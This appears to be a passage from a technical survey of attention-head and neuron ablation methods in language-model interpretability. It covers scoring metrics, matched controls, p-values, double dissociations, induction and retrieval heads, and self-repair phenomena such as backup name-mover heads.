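The effect of the same ablation can look large or negligible depending on the score. Suppose the ablation changes only the logit of the right answer, lowering it by 1, and that one wrong answer has all the remaining probability.

| Probability of right answer | Accuracy | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.973 | Still right | −0.017 | −0.017 | −1 |
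| 0.6 → 0.356 | Right to wrong | −0.244 | −0.523 | −1 |
| 0.001 → 0.0004 | Still wrong | −0.0006 | −0.999 | −1 |

Accuracy changes only in the middle row. When a model gets everything wrong (the floor), accuracy cannot fall further, and when it gets nearly everything right (the ceiling), a large loss of confidence may leave every answer unchanged. Probability also changes little at both ends. Log-probability works well at the floor but changes little when the model is almost certain. Only the change in logit difference is the same in every row.

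Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In one experiment, they changed a name so that the other person became the right answer, then copied single heads' outputs from the original run into the changed run. The original answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the changed run, so no head could lower it by more than that, and their cut-off for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of two heads known to oppose the right name lowered it by only 0.022, so they would have missed that head using probability alone, but the logit difference detected both. A head that raises the logits of all names equally also does not change the logit difference, which is useful for studying how the model picks the right name.

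A drawback of the logit difference is that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. The difference between "Mary" and "John" can rise because "John" falls, even if an unrelated name gains on "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a stricter score, which measures the correct name's lead over either the repeated name or an unrelated third name, whichever is higher. On this score the average effect was still positive in all four models, but the interval excluded zero in only two.

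Restricting the prompts to those the model can handle can also help, provided that the researcher sets the rule in advance. Erramilli first required 95% accuracy in choosing among the three colours, and stopped when the model reached only 92.97%. The second version kept only the prompts on which the model chose the right value by a set margin, 85% of the total. Any result then applies only to such prompts. The right value was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary on only 24% of all prompts.

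### Random and layer-matched controls

Researchers use held-out data to measure the size of an effect, and they compare S with random sets of the same size and type to judge whether the effect is unusual. A layer-matched control also takes the same number of components from each layer as S does. Every later layer builds on the output of the first, so removing almost any early head may do general damage. If S contains mostly early heads and the random sets contain mostly later ones, S may look special only because of its position.

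Erramilli matched controls more closely still, pairing each of the eight chosen heads with a head from the same layer that shared its keys and values and had a similar output size, but attended little to the right value. On 256 new prompts, mean-ablating the chosen heads lowered the right value's lead by 3.454, compared with 0.170 for the controls. With zero ablation the drops were 4.080 and 0.528, so the controls' effect tripled while the chosen heads' rose by less than a fifth. Controls therefore need the same kind of ablation as S. Because this design uses only one control set, it doesn't show how much control sets differ from each other.

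With many random sets, a researcher can calculate a Monte Carlo p-value. Assume that the discovery ranking was worthless, so that S is just one more random set. If the researcher draws B others, S is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that k or fewer of the B sets match or beat it is therefore

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

If none of 1,000 random sets matches S, p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Using k/B instead would give p = 0. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is dangerous when there are many tests. If geneticists test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them. The same would happen to about 37 of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons if each were tested this way.

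The number of random draws also limits how small p can be. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared zeroing selected heads with zeroing random ones, averaged over five random draws for each number of heads. A p-value based on five draws can't go below 1/6. Their main evidence is instead a regression over many set sizes and similar results in 15 models. A researcher who tests 144 heads separately and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 144 needs at least 2,879 draws before any head can pass.

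A small p-value rules out only the assumption that the ranking was no better than chance. If heads differ at all and their ranking is stable, the top five will have a larger effect than nearly every random set of five, however small the differences are. The size of the effect and whether it appears on other tasks are better evidence of whether the heads mediate the behavior.

### A worked example in GPT-2 small

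In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang applied most of these checks to one simple behaviour. The model read four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to continue with the fourth. Huang used 100 such sequences to choose heads and another 100 to test them. The unrelated task was completing sums such as "Q: 7+5=".

The first problem was a bug in an existing program that Huang was auditing, which zeroed a slice of the attention output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. Across the 144 heads, its measured effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Controls could not have corrected the original list, because they would have compared one arbitrary slice with others.

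Huang used log-probability instead of accuracy to measure damage. The model scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on the sums, so accuracy would have hidden moderate damage on the first task and all damage on the second. Log-probability averaged −0.83 on copying, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the right word, so it could still rise or fall even though accuracy was near its ceiling.

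On the held-out sequences, zeroing one of the five chosen heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five, so p = 0.001 for both comparisons. Layer matching was a fair test because three of the five heads are in the first layer and one is in the second. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the chosen heads did not rank highest by chance.

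Zeroing these heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sums, by about 0.273, which is a reason not to call them copying heads. The difference between the tasks was 0.139, and 77 of the 1,000 random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed beforehand to a single rerun. Zeroing the heads again had a larger effect than either control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The results support a repeatable effect on copying, but they don't show that the effect is specific to copying.

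However, the sums are an awkward comparison because the model can't do them, so a drop in their score may reflect general disruption more than any loss of arithmetic. The table of scores also shows that log-probability is more sensitive at floor performance, which could make the heads look less specific than they are. A second task of similar difficulty would have been fairer.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family with 72 heads, the faulty code again gave unrelated results (r = 0.001), and the chosen heads again beat both controls. The difference between the tasks was clear in this model, at 0.492 for the chosen heads and 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). Specificity therefore held in DistilGPT2 but not in the larger model, although both were tested on the same tasks.

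Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the 0.412 may come from losing the heads' constant output, and mean ablation would show how much. The study also used a single split of the data. For both the 0.412 and the control figures, Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects. The 0.412 therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together, which could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

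### A protocol

1. Define the behaviour, the score and the rule for including prompts before examining any component. Check that the intact model is neither at the floor nor at the ceiling, and choose at least one other task for which the same is true.
2. Divide the prompts into discovery data, reference data for computing average outputs, and held-out data. Use different names and templates in each.
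3. Test the code. Ablating one head should change that head's block before the output matrix and no other, and switching the ablation off should restore the original output exactly.
4. Screen the components on the discovery data. If a gradient, an attention pattern or a probe supplied the ranking, ablate the top candidates to confirm their effects, along with a random sample of the rest.
5. Freeze S, and write down the predicted direction of each effect, the range of boost strengths and the comparisons to come.
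6. On the held-out data, ablate the members of S one at a time and all together. Use mean ablation as the main test and zero ablation as a harsher check, then boost S over the planned range.
7. Do exactly the same to at least 1,000 random sets and 1,000 layer-matched sets that exclude the members of S. If that costs too much, use fewer and accept a larger minimum p-value. Calculate (k + 1)/(B + 1), and correct for the number of sets or components tested.
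8. Repeat the interventions on the other tasks, and compare the difference between tasks with the same difference for the control sets.
9. Report the size of every effect with an interval that allows for shared templates, including the effects that went the wrong way. If a result is borderline, fix the size of one larger rerun in advance and publish it whatever it shows.

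## Whether the effect is specific to the behaviour

Premise 4 requires that removing or boosting S change the behaviour under test much more than it changes unrelated behaviours. Removing Juli Huang's copying heads from GPT-2 small also made the model worse at sums, which left this premise in doubt. The damage on two tasks is hard to compare because some tasks are much easier to damage than others.

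### Single and double dissociations

Researchers who study brain damage face the same problem, since an injury that ruins one ability may have weakened the patient in general. They usually look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability but not the second, and another injury does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. A double dissociation in a transformer would mean that removing one set of heads or neurons harms task A but not task B, while removing another set harms B but not A.

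A single dissociation, where removing S harms task A but spares task B, is weaker evidence. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which covers experiments that disturb the brain with magnetic pulses, warns that one task may be less sensitive than the other. Suppose each task offers two answers, and the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit difference. Task A is hard, with d = 1, and task B is easy, with d = 6. Neither S nor T has a special role in either task. Removing S lowers d by 2 on both tasks, and removing T lowers it by 1 on both.

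| Probability of the right answer | Task A (hard) | Task B (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove S | 73% → 27% | 99.8% → 98.2% |
| Remove T | 73% → 50% | 99.8% → 99.3% |

Removing S reduces the logit difference by exactly the same amount on tasks A and B. S seems specific to task A when judged by the scores, which fall by 46 points on task A and by less than 2 on task B.

Suppose that removing T had left task A at 73% and cut task B to 50%. General damage couldn't explain this result. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, which assumes that both scores depend on one shared resource and never fall when there is more of it. Removing S hurts task A more than removing T does, so removing S must leave less of the resource. But removing T hurts task B more than removing S does, so removing T must leave less, which is a contradiction.

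Evidence for a double dissociation comes from comparing the effects of two removals on the same task. Comparing two tasks under the same removal can mislead. Suppose light general damage lowers the score on task A by 20 points and on task B by 2, while heavy general damage lowers A by 23, because it has reached chance, and B by 48. The heavy damage is worse for both tasks, so this is not a double dissociation. It can look like one because the light damage mainly harms A and the heavy damage mainly harms B.

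Even a true double dissociation doesn't establish that the model has two separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long literature in which networks with no clearly separable parts produced double dissociations. In language models, different symptoms can also come from overlapping sets of heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of heads whose removal made a model's language resemble that of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Over 13 pairs, the sets shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging attention causes different kinds of language errors from damaging MLP layers, but cautions against equating parts of a transformer with brain areas.

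### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested specificity on two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

They first scored every unit of a model on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from single MLP neurons. Both scoring methods refine attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the slope over five points between the altered prompt and the original, which helps when the slope at one end is close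 to zero. RelP uses modified rules for the backward pass, for example treating attention weights as constants.

They zeroed the circuits on 200 held-out prompts per task and calculated three measures.

- Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy without a random set of the same size and type, minus the accuracy without the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
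- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five circuits.

The gap compares the effects of removing different circuits on the same task, as the proof requires. With two tasks, a positive gap on both would be a double dissociation. General damage can't produce a positive gap on every task, because one of the circuits must do the least damage.

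| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task little more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference averages 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Neuron circuits are specific to their task in all five models, with average differences of 17.5 to 43.5 points, but very few neurons recur across examples.

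The result for the coarser circuits is weaker evidence about attention heads than it seems, because a single MLP block is so large (9,216 neurons in Gemma 2 2B). Under EAP-IG, an example's list typically included 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in the Gemma models, 17 to 28 of the 28 in the Llama models and 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen. Such lists have to overlap, and a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. The necessity figures for such circuits are also hard to interpret. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B, for example, consisted of 24 MLP blocks and no heads, which left only two blocks outside it, too few to form a random set of the same size and type.

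Li and Subramani partly addressed the overlap by separating the units that two circuits share from those exclusive to one. For this test, they used stricter circuits, made only of units that appeared in every example's list. Removing the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the units exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since removing its exclusive units cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

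Few neurons recurred across examples, but removing them had a large effect on most tasks. On the Mary and John task, however, it left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani ran a further test in Gemma 2 2B that suggests why, using sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A researcher who keeps only the recurring components may therefore discard the ones that produce the answer.

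The two scoring methods also find largely different circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 for heads and blocks. The choice of method therefore changed the head and block circuits more than the choice of task did. The contrast between coarse and neuron circuits holds under both methods, but only in models of up to four billion parameters and on tasks with short answers.

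Removing a small set of heads can have a more specific effect than removing these circuits. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports removing one to five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B. On a task labelled "language", removing a single head cut accuracy from 100% to 18.2%, while the average on general tests fell by 0.2 points. On a chemistry test, removing five heads chosen in the same way lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so the method doesn't find heads with a large effect for every task.

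### The heads credited with in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that attention heads called induction heads account for most of it. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit, which makes the model more likely to repeat the sequence.

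Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of this difference. They called their evidence causal for small models but only correlational for large ones, because they did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they also found one induction head that matched words across English, French and German as well as copying, and another that put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. The term "induction head" therefore describes how a head behaves on repeated random tokens, and the same head may do other things on ordinary text.

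Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether induction heads or function-vector heads are responsible for this ability. A function-vector head adds a vector that represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then insert a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

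Yin and Steinhardt scored the attention heads of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on induction and on function-vector behaviour. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related, because in most models the top heads on one score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore lower few-shot accuracy only because some of them also carry a function vector.

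To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, except any in the top 2% for function vectors, and then did the reverse. They used mean ablation and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads. The table shows the results for models with more than a billion parameters.

| Heads removed | Accuracy with ten solved examples | Advantage of the 500th token over the 50th |
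|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large drop | Smaller effect |
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as removing random heads | Larger effect |

Function-vector heads matter more for the first measure and induction heads for the second, so one shared resource can't explain both columns. This is close to a double dissociation, though the difference on the second measure shrinks as models grow, and in the smallest model both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The larger sets of removed heads could also overlap among lower-scoring heads, because Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads but spared only the top 2% of the other kind.

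Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, which would have supported the older claim. However, Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, since Olsson and colleagues measured loss rather than few-shot accuracy. A head's role can also change during training. In models with public checkpoints, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, but no induction head developed from a function-vector head.

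*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) compares induction heads with "repetition neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B. Repetition neurons are MLP neurons that are more active in the 30 tokens after a model starts repeating itself than in the 30 before. In each of five tasks, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new sequence, such as "XHXH", followed a pattern. Doan and colleagues measured recall, the share of sequences with the pattern that the model recognised.

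Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered recall by 38 to 68 points, while zeroing 250 in the middle layers lowered it by 2 to 7 points. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) lowered recall by 53 to 77 points. Removing random neurons and heads together had almost no effect.

Part of the drop comes from a shift towards answering "no pattern". Without the induction heads, the model's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points on "XHXH" sequences but rose by 15 points on sequences with no pattern. The test contained equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. The effect of zeroing the late neurons is also not specific to the behaviour, since it lowered BLEU by 3.6 to 12 points on translation into English. Zeroing the middle-layer neurons lowered it by less than one point.

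Removing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition in generated text, so Doan and colleagues recommend it as a way to curb repetition without losing in-context learning. As evidence about mechanism, this is a single dissociation. Repetition may be easier to disturb than pattern recognition, since removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. A double dissociation would need another set of components whose removal harms pattern recognition but spares repetition, but removing either the late neurons or the induction heads reduced both.

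### Finding an answer in a long text

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports a much stronger separation. It uses questions whose answer depends on one relevant sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question and the sentence may share no words, so the model can't find the answer by matching words. For example, it may have to read "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki", the person the text connects with that place.

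Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the token the model is about to produce. These methods miss a head that reads "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki". The new method, LOCOS, scores each head by its direct effect on the right answer:

score = logit added from the relevant sentence − logit added from an equally long stretch of other text

The second term is an average over the rest of the text. Subtracting it filters out heads that promote the answer regardless of where they attend.

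Gema and colleagues removed the top heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families by replacing each head's query vector with its average, so that what the head attended to no longer depended on the question. They measured retrieval on 800 held-out prompts with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the right answer. Removing 50 heads from Qwen3-8B lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Removing 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method lowered it only to 0.292, and removing random heads, in sets of various sizes, left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

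These results could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, and removing such heads lowers that logit almost by definition. To check this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from other parts of the text. Retrieval stayed near normal, so removing support for the answer isn't enough to cause the collapse in retrieval.

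The test of specificity used three other tasks: naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions and doing simple sums such as 47 + 23. The dissociation score is the proportional drop in retrieval minus the proportional drop in average accuracy on these three tasks. A score of 1 means that retrieval is lost entirely and average accuracy on the other tasks is unchanged. In all six models, the heads chosen by LOCOS gave a higher peak score than those chosen by any other method, and accuracy on the other tasks stayed near normal.

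This is good evidence that the heads aren't needed for everything, but it is another single dissociation, and its tasks differ in difficulty. Retrieval was already hard for the intact model, while the sums and city questions were easy. The spared tasks also have short prompts, so the heads could help the model handle long texts in general. Testing a sum at the end of an equally long prompt would help to distinguish this from a role specific to retrieval. Finding a second set of heads whose removal harms recall or arithmetic but not retrieval would complete the double dissociation.

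Removing the heads also lowered scores in five of the six models when the answer appeared word for word in the text, though by less than on questions that need interpretation, so "retrieval from the prompt" describes their role better than "non-literal retrieval". The effect also carried over to tests that weren't used to select the heads. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions about the movements of an object. The effect carried over less well in the other model families. In the Gemma and OLMo models, removing heads chosen by an earlier method lowered accuracy more on the questions that combine facts.

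### Neurons and heads in the same models

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on neurons and on heads. They compared how models represent the harmfulness of a request in ordinary conversation and when they can call external tools. They computed a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. For each neuron in four late MLP layers, they then measured how much its contribution along this direction differed between harmful and harmless requests in each setting. They assigned a neuron to a setting's set if this difference was much larger in that setting than in the other.

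They mean-ablated each setting's neurons in both settings, using requests not used to select them, and measured how far the final layer's state moved along that setting's harm direction. They also ablated a random set matched by layer and size of contribution. In all seven dense models (those that run every neuron on every token), ablating a setting's own neurons had a larger effect than ablating the other setting's neurons or the random set. This held in both settings, which makes it a double dissociation.

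Rodríguez and colleagues did not consistently find this crossover with attention heads. They see the contrast with MLP neurons as consistent with earlier evidence that MLP units are more specialised than heads. It may also arise partly because there are far more neurons than heads to choose from.

The researchers chose neurons that contributed more in one setting and then measured a closely related quantity, so the neuron result follows partly from the selection. However, an analogous procedure for heads did not reliably give the same result. The researchers also measured only the model's internal state. Their result supports a claim about which neurons contribute to the representation of harm in each setting, but showing that these neurons mediate refusal would require the same crossover in the model's replies.

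## Redundancy and self-repair after ablation

Removing a set of heads sometimes barely changes a behaviour that those heads mediate, so premise 1 can be false even when the conclusion is true. The backup pair was an artificial example of this. In real models, at least three arrangements can make an ablation look harmless, and each has different implications.

Suppose head P contributes 4 to a score that one other component, Q, also affects. Q may be a duplicate that always supplies the same signal, with the score equal to the larger of the two. It may be a backup that adds 3 only when P is missing. Or it may be an opponent that subtracts three quarters of whatever P adds.

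| Role of Q | Q's output, before and after removing P | Score, intact | Score without P | Score without P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active duplicate | 4 → 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup that becomes active | 0 → 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Opponent that relaxes | −3 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing P alone never lowers the score by more than 1 point. If Q is a duplicate or backup of P, removing Q as well lowers the score by another 3 or 4 points, so the drop from removing P alone leaves out most of their combined contribution. If Q opposes P, removing Q as well doesn't change the score further. In that case, the small drop from removing P accurately measures their combined contribution, although it understates P's own output.

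When two components supply the same signal, one can hide the effect of ablating the other only if their contributions to the score don't simply add. If each added 4 to a logit difference, removing one would lower it by 4. Duplicates are therefore mainly a problem when a later component responds about as strongly to one signal as to both, or when the score is accuracy or a probability close to 1.

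### The arithmetic of self-repair

Backups and relaxing opponents both change their output after the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measure it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. Ablating it reduces that effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up for 60% of the lost direct effect.

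This is a net figure, so the result would be the same if one later head's contribution fell by 0.2 because it depended on the ablated head, while another's rose by 0.5. Self-repair above 0.5 would mean that the model predicts the right token better without the head. Negative self-repair for a head that supported the right token means that later components made the loss worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

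### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name, excludes it and copies the other name.

1. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. "Induction heads" send a similar signal by another route, with help from "previous token heads".
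2. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition heads" pick up this signal and pass it on in a form that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover heads" therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.
4. Two "negative name mover heads" also attend to names, but lower their logits.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names in general by calculating which tokens each head would promote if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

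They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the answer, they found new ones and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John", the wrong answer.

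This redundancy also affects tests that keep only a proposed circuit. The 26 heads alone reached 87% of the whole model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did at least as well, with a gap of 0.1, so this faithfulness test couldn't detect the missing backups. A completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results, did detect them. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search chose the heads to remove. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

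The negative heads contribute to the repair too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7). If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. Removing the components that copy "Mary" weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head subtracts less from its logit. They found that this mechanism explains 39% of self-repair in a narrow task and that other mechanisms also contribute.

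The backups are already partly active before ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Removing the three name movers raised their contribution to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much different parts of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, contributed to the repair. They zeroed the ten heads that most strongly supported the right name, excluding the heads that suppress copying. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker suppression by the copy-suppressing heads accounted for 0.32, all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final rescaling of the residual stream for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net total over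 many components, so some of it may come from other components that work against the right name but that the researchers hadn't identified.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause this backup behaviour by favouring models with more than one way to reach the same answer. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

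The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resampled the output of one whole layer at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although they had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

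Two changes partly compensated for ablating an attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which tended to lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the ablated layer had promoted that answer. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations of layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, nearly all of which came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

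It is unclear why models would learn to compensate for damage that does not occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks a component, so models with redundant paths learn better.

Self-repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads worth 0.5 of the logit difference from Pythia models of six sizes, on the Mary and John task. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, so its score ended slightly higher than before the ablation. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. Much of the gap comes from heads that suppress copying. They subtracted about 1.1 from the intact score in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to lift. Ablations may therefore be easier to interpret in larger models on this task, but McGrath and colleagues measured 70%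 self-repair in a fairly large model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Normalisation, erasure neurons and noise

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. They resampled individual heads in several model families, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, including heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which has no attention or MLP layer after it.

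Only the final normalisation can explain repair in those heads. It divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows by a factor of S/S′. This is the reverse of the shrinkage that a strong boost causes. For a head in the last layer,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

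If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, although no other component has changed its output. The effect is smaller when the score is smaller. With a logit difference of 3.56, the same change in scale adds back only about 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the fraction repaired takes extreme values, and they had to limit it to 0–100% per token. The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head, which they picked because it shows the effect well, the remaining contributions grew on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

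Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP response to individual neurons. On over 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one ablated head's direct effect. Such neurons often counteracted the head before the ablation and subtracted less after it, which Rushing and Nanda call "anti-erasure". The compensating neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

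Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, and for some heads the direct effect hardly predicted the ablation's result. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

They tentatively suggest that backups exist because each layer may correct errors that remain in the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads could then be capable of the same correction, and the earliest would leave the others little to correct. When they fed the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports this explanation. They also note informally, as evidence against it, that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be repaired.

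### Neurons that matter only together

Redundancy among neurons can also hide their effects in ablation tests. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) examines "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that an attribution method links to a particular fact. For the capital of Tanzania, for example, suppressing either of two groups of these neurons alone might barely change the probability of "Dodoma", while suppressing both would lower it sharply.

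They call a set of neurons "degenerate" for a fact if it meets two conditions:

- Suppressing any part of the set lowers the probability of the right answer by at most a small threshold, T_low.
- Suppressing the whole set lowers it by more than a larger threshold, T_high.

The term "degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can perform the same function. Chen and colleagues point out that each degenerate neuron may also store other facts, so a model could still recall Tanzania's capital after losing one, but get another fact wrong.

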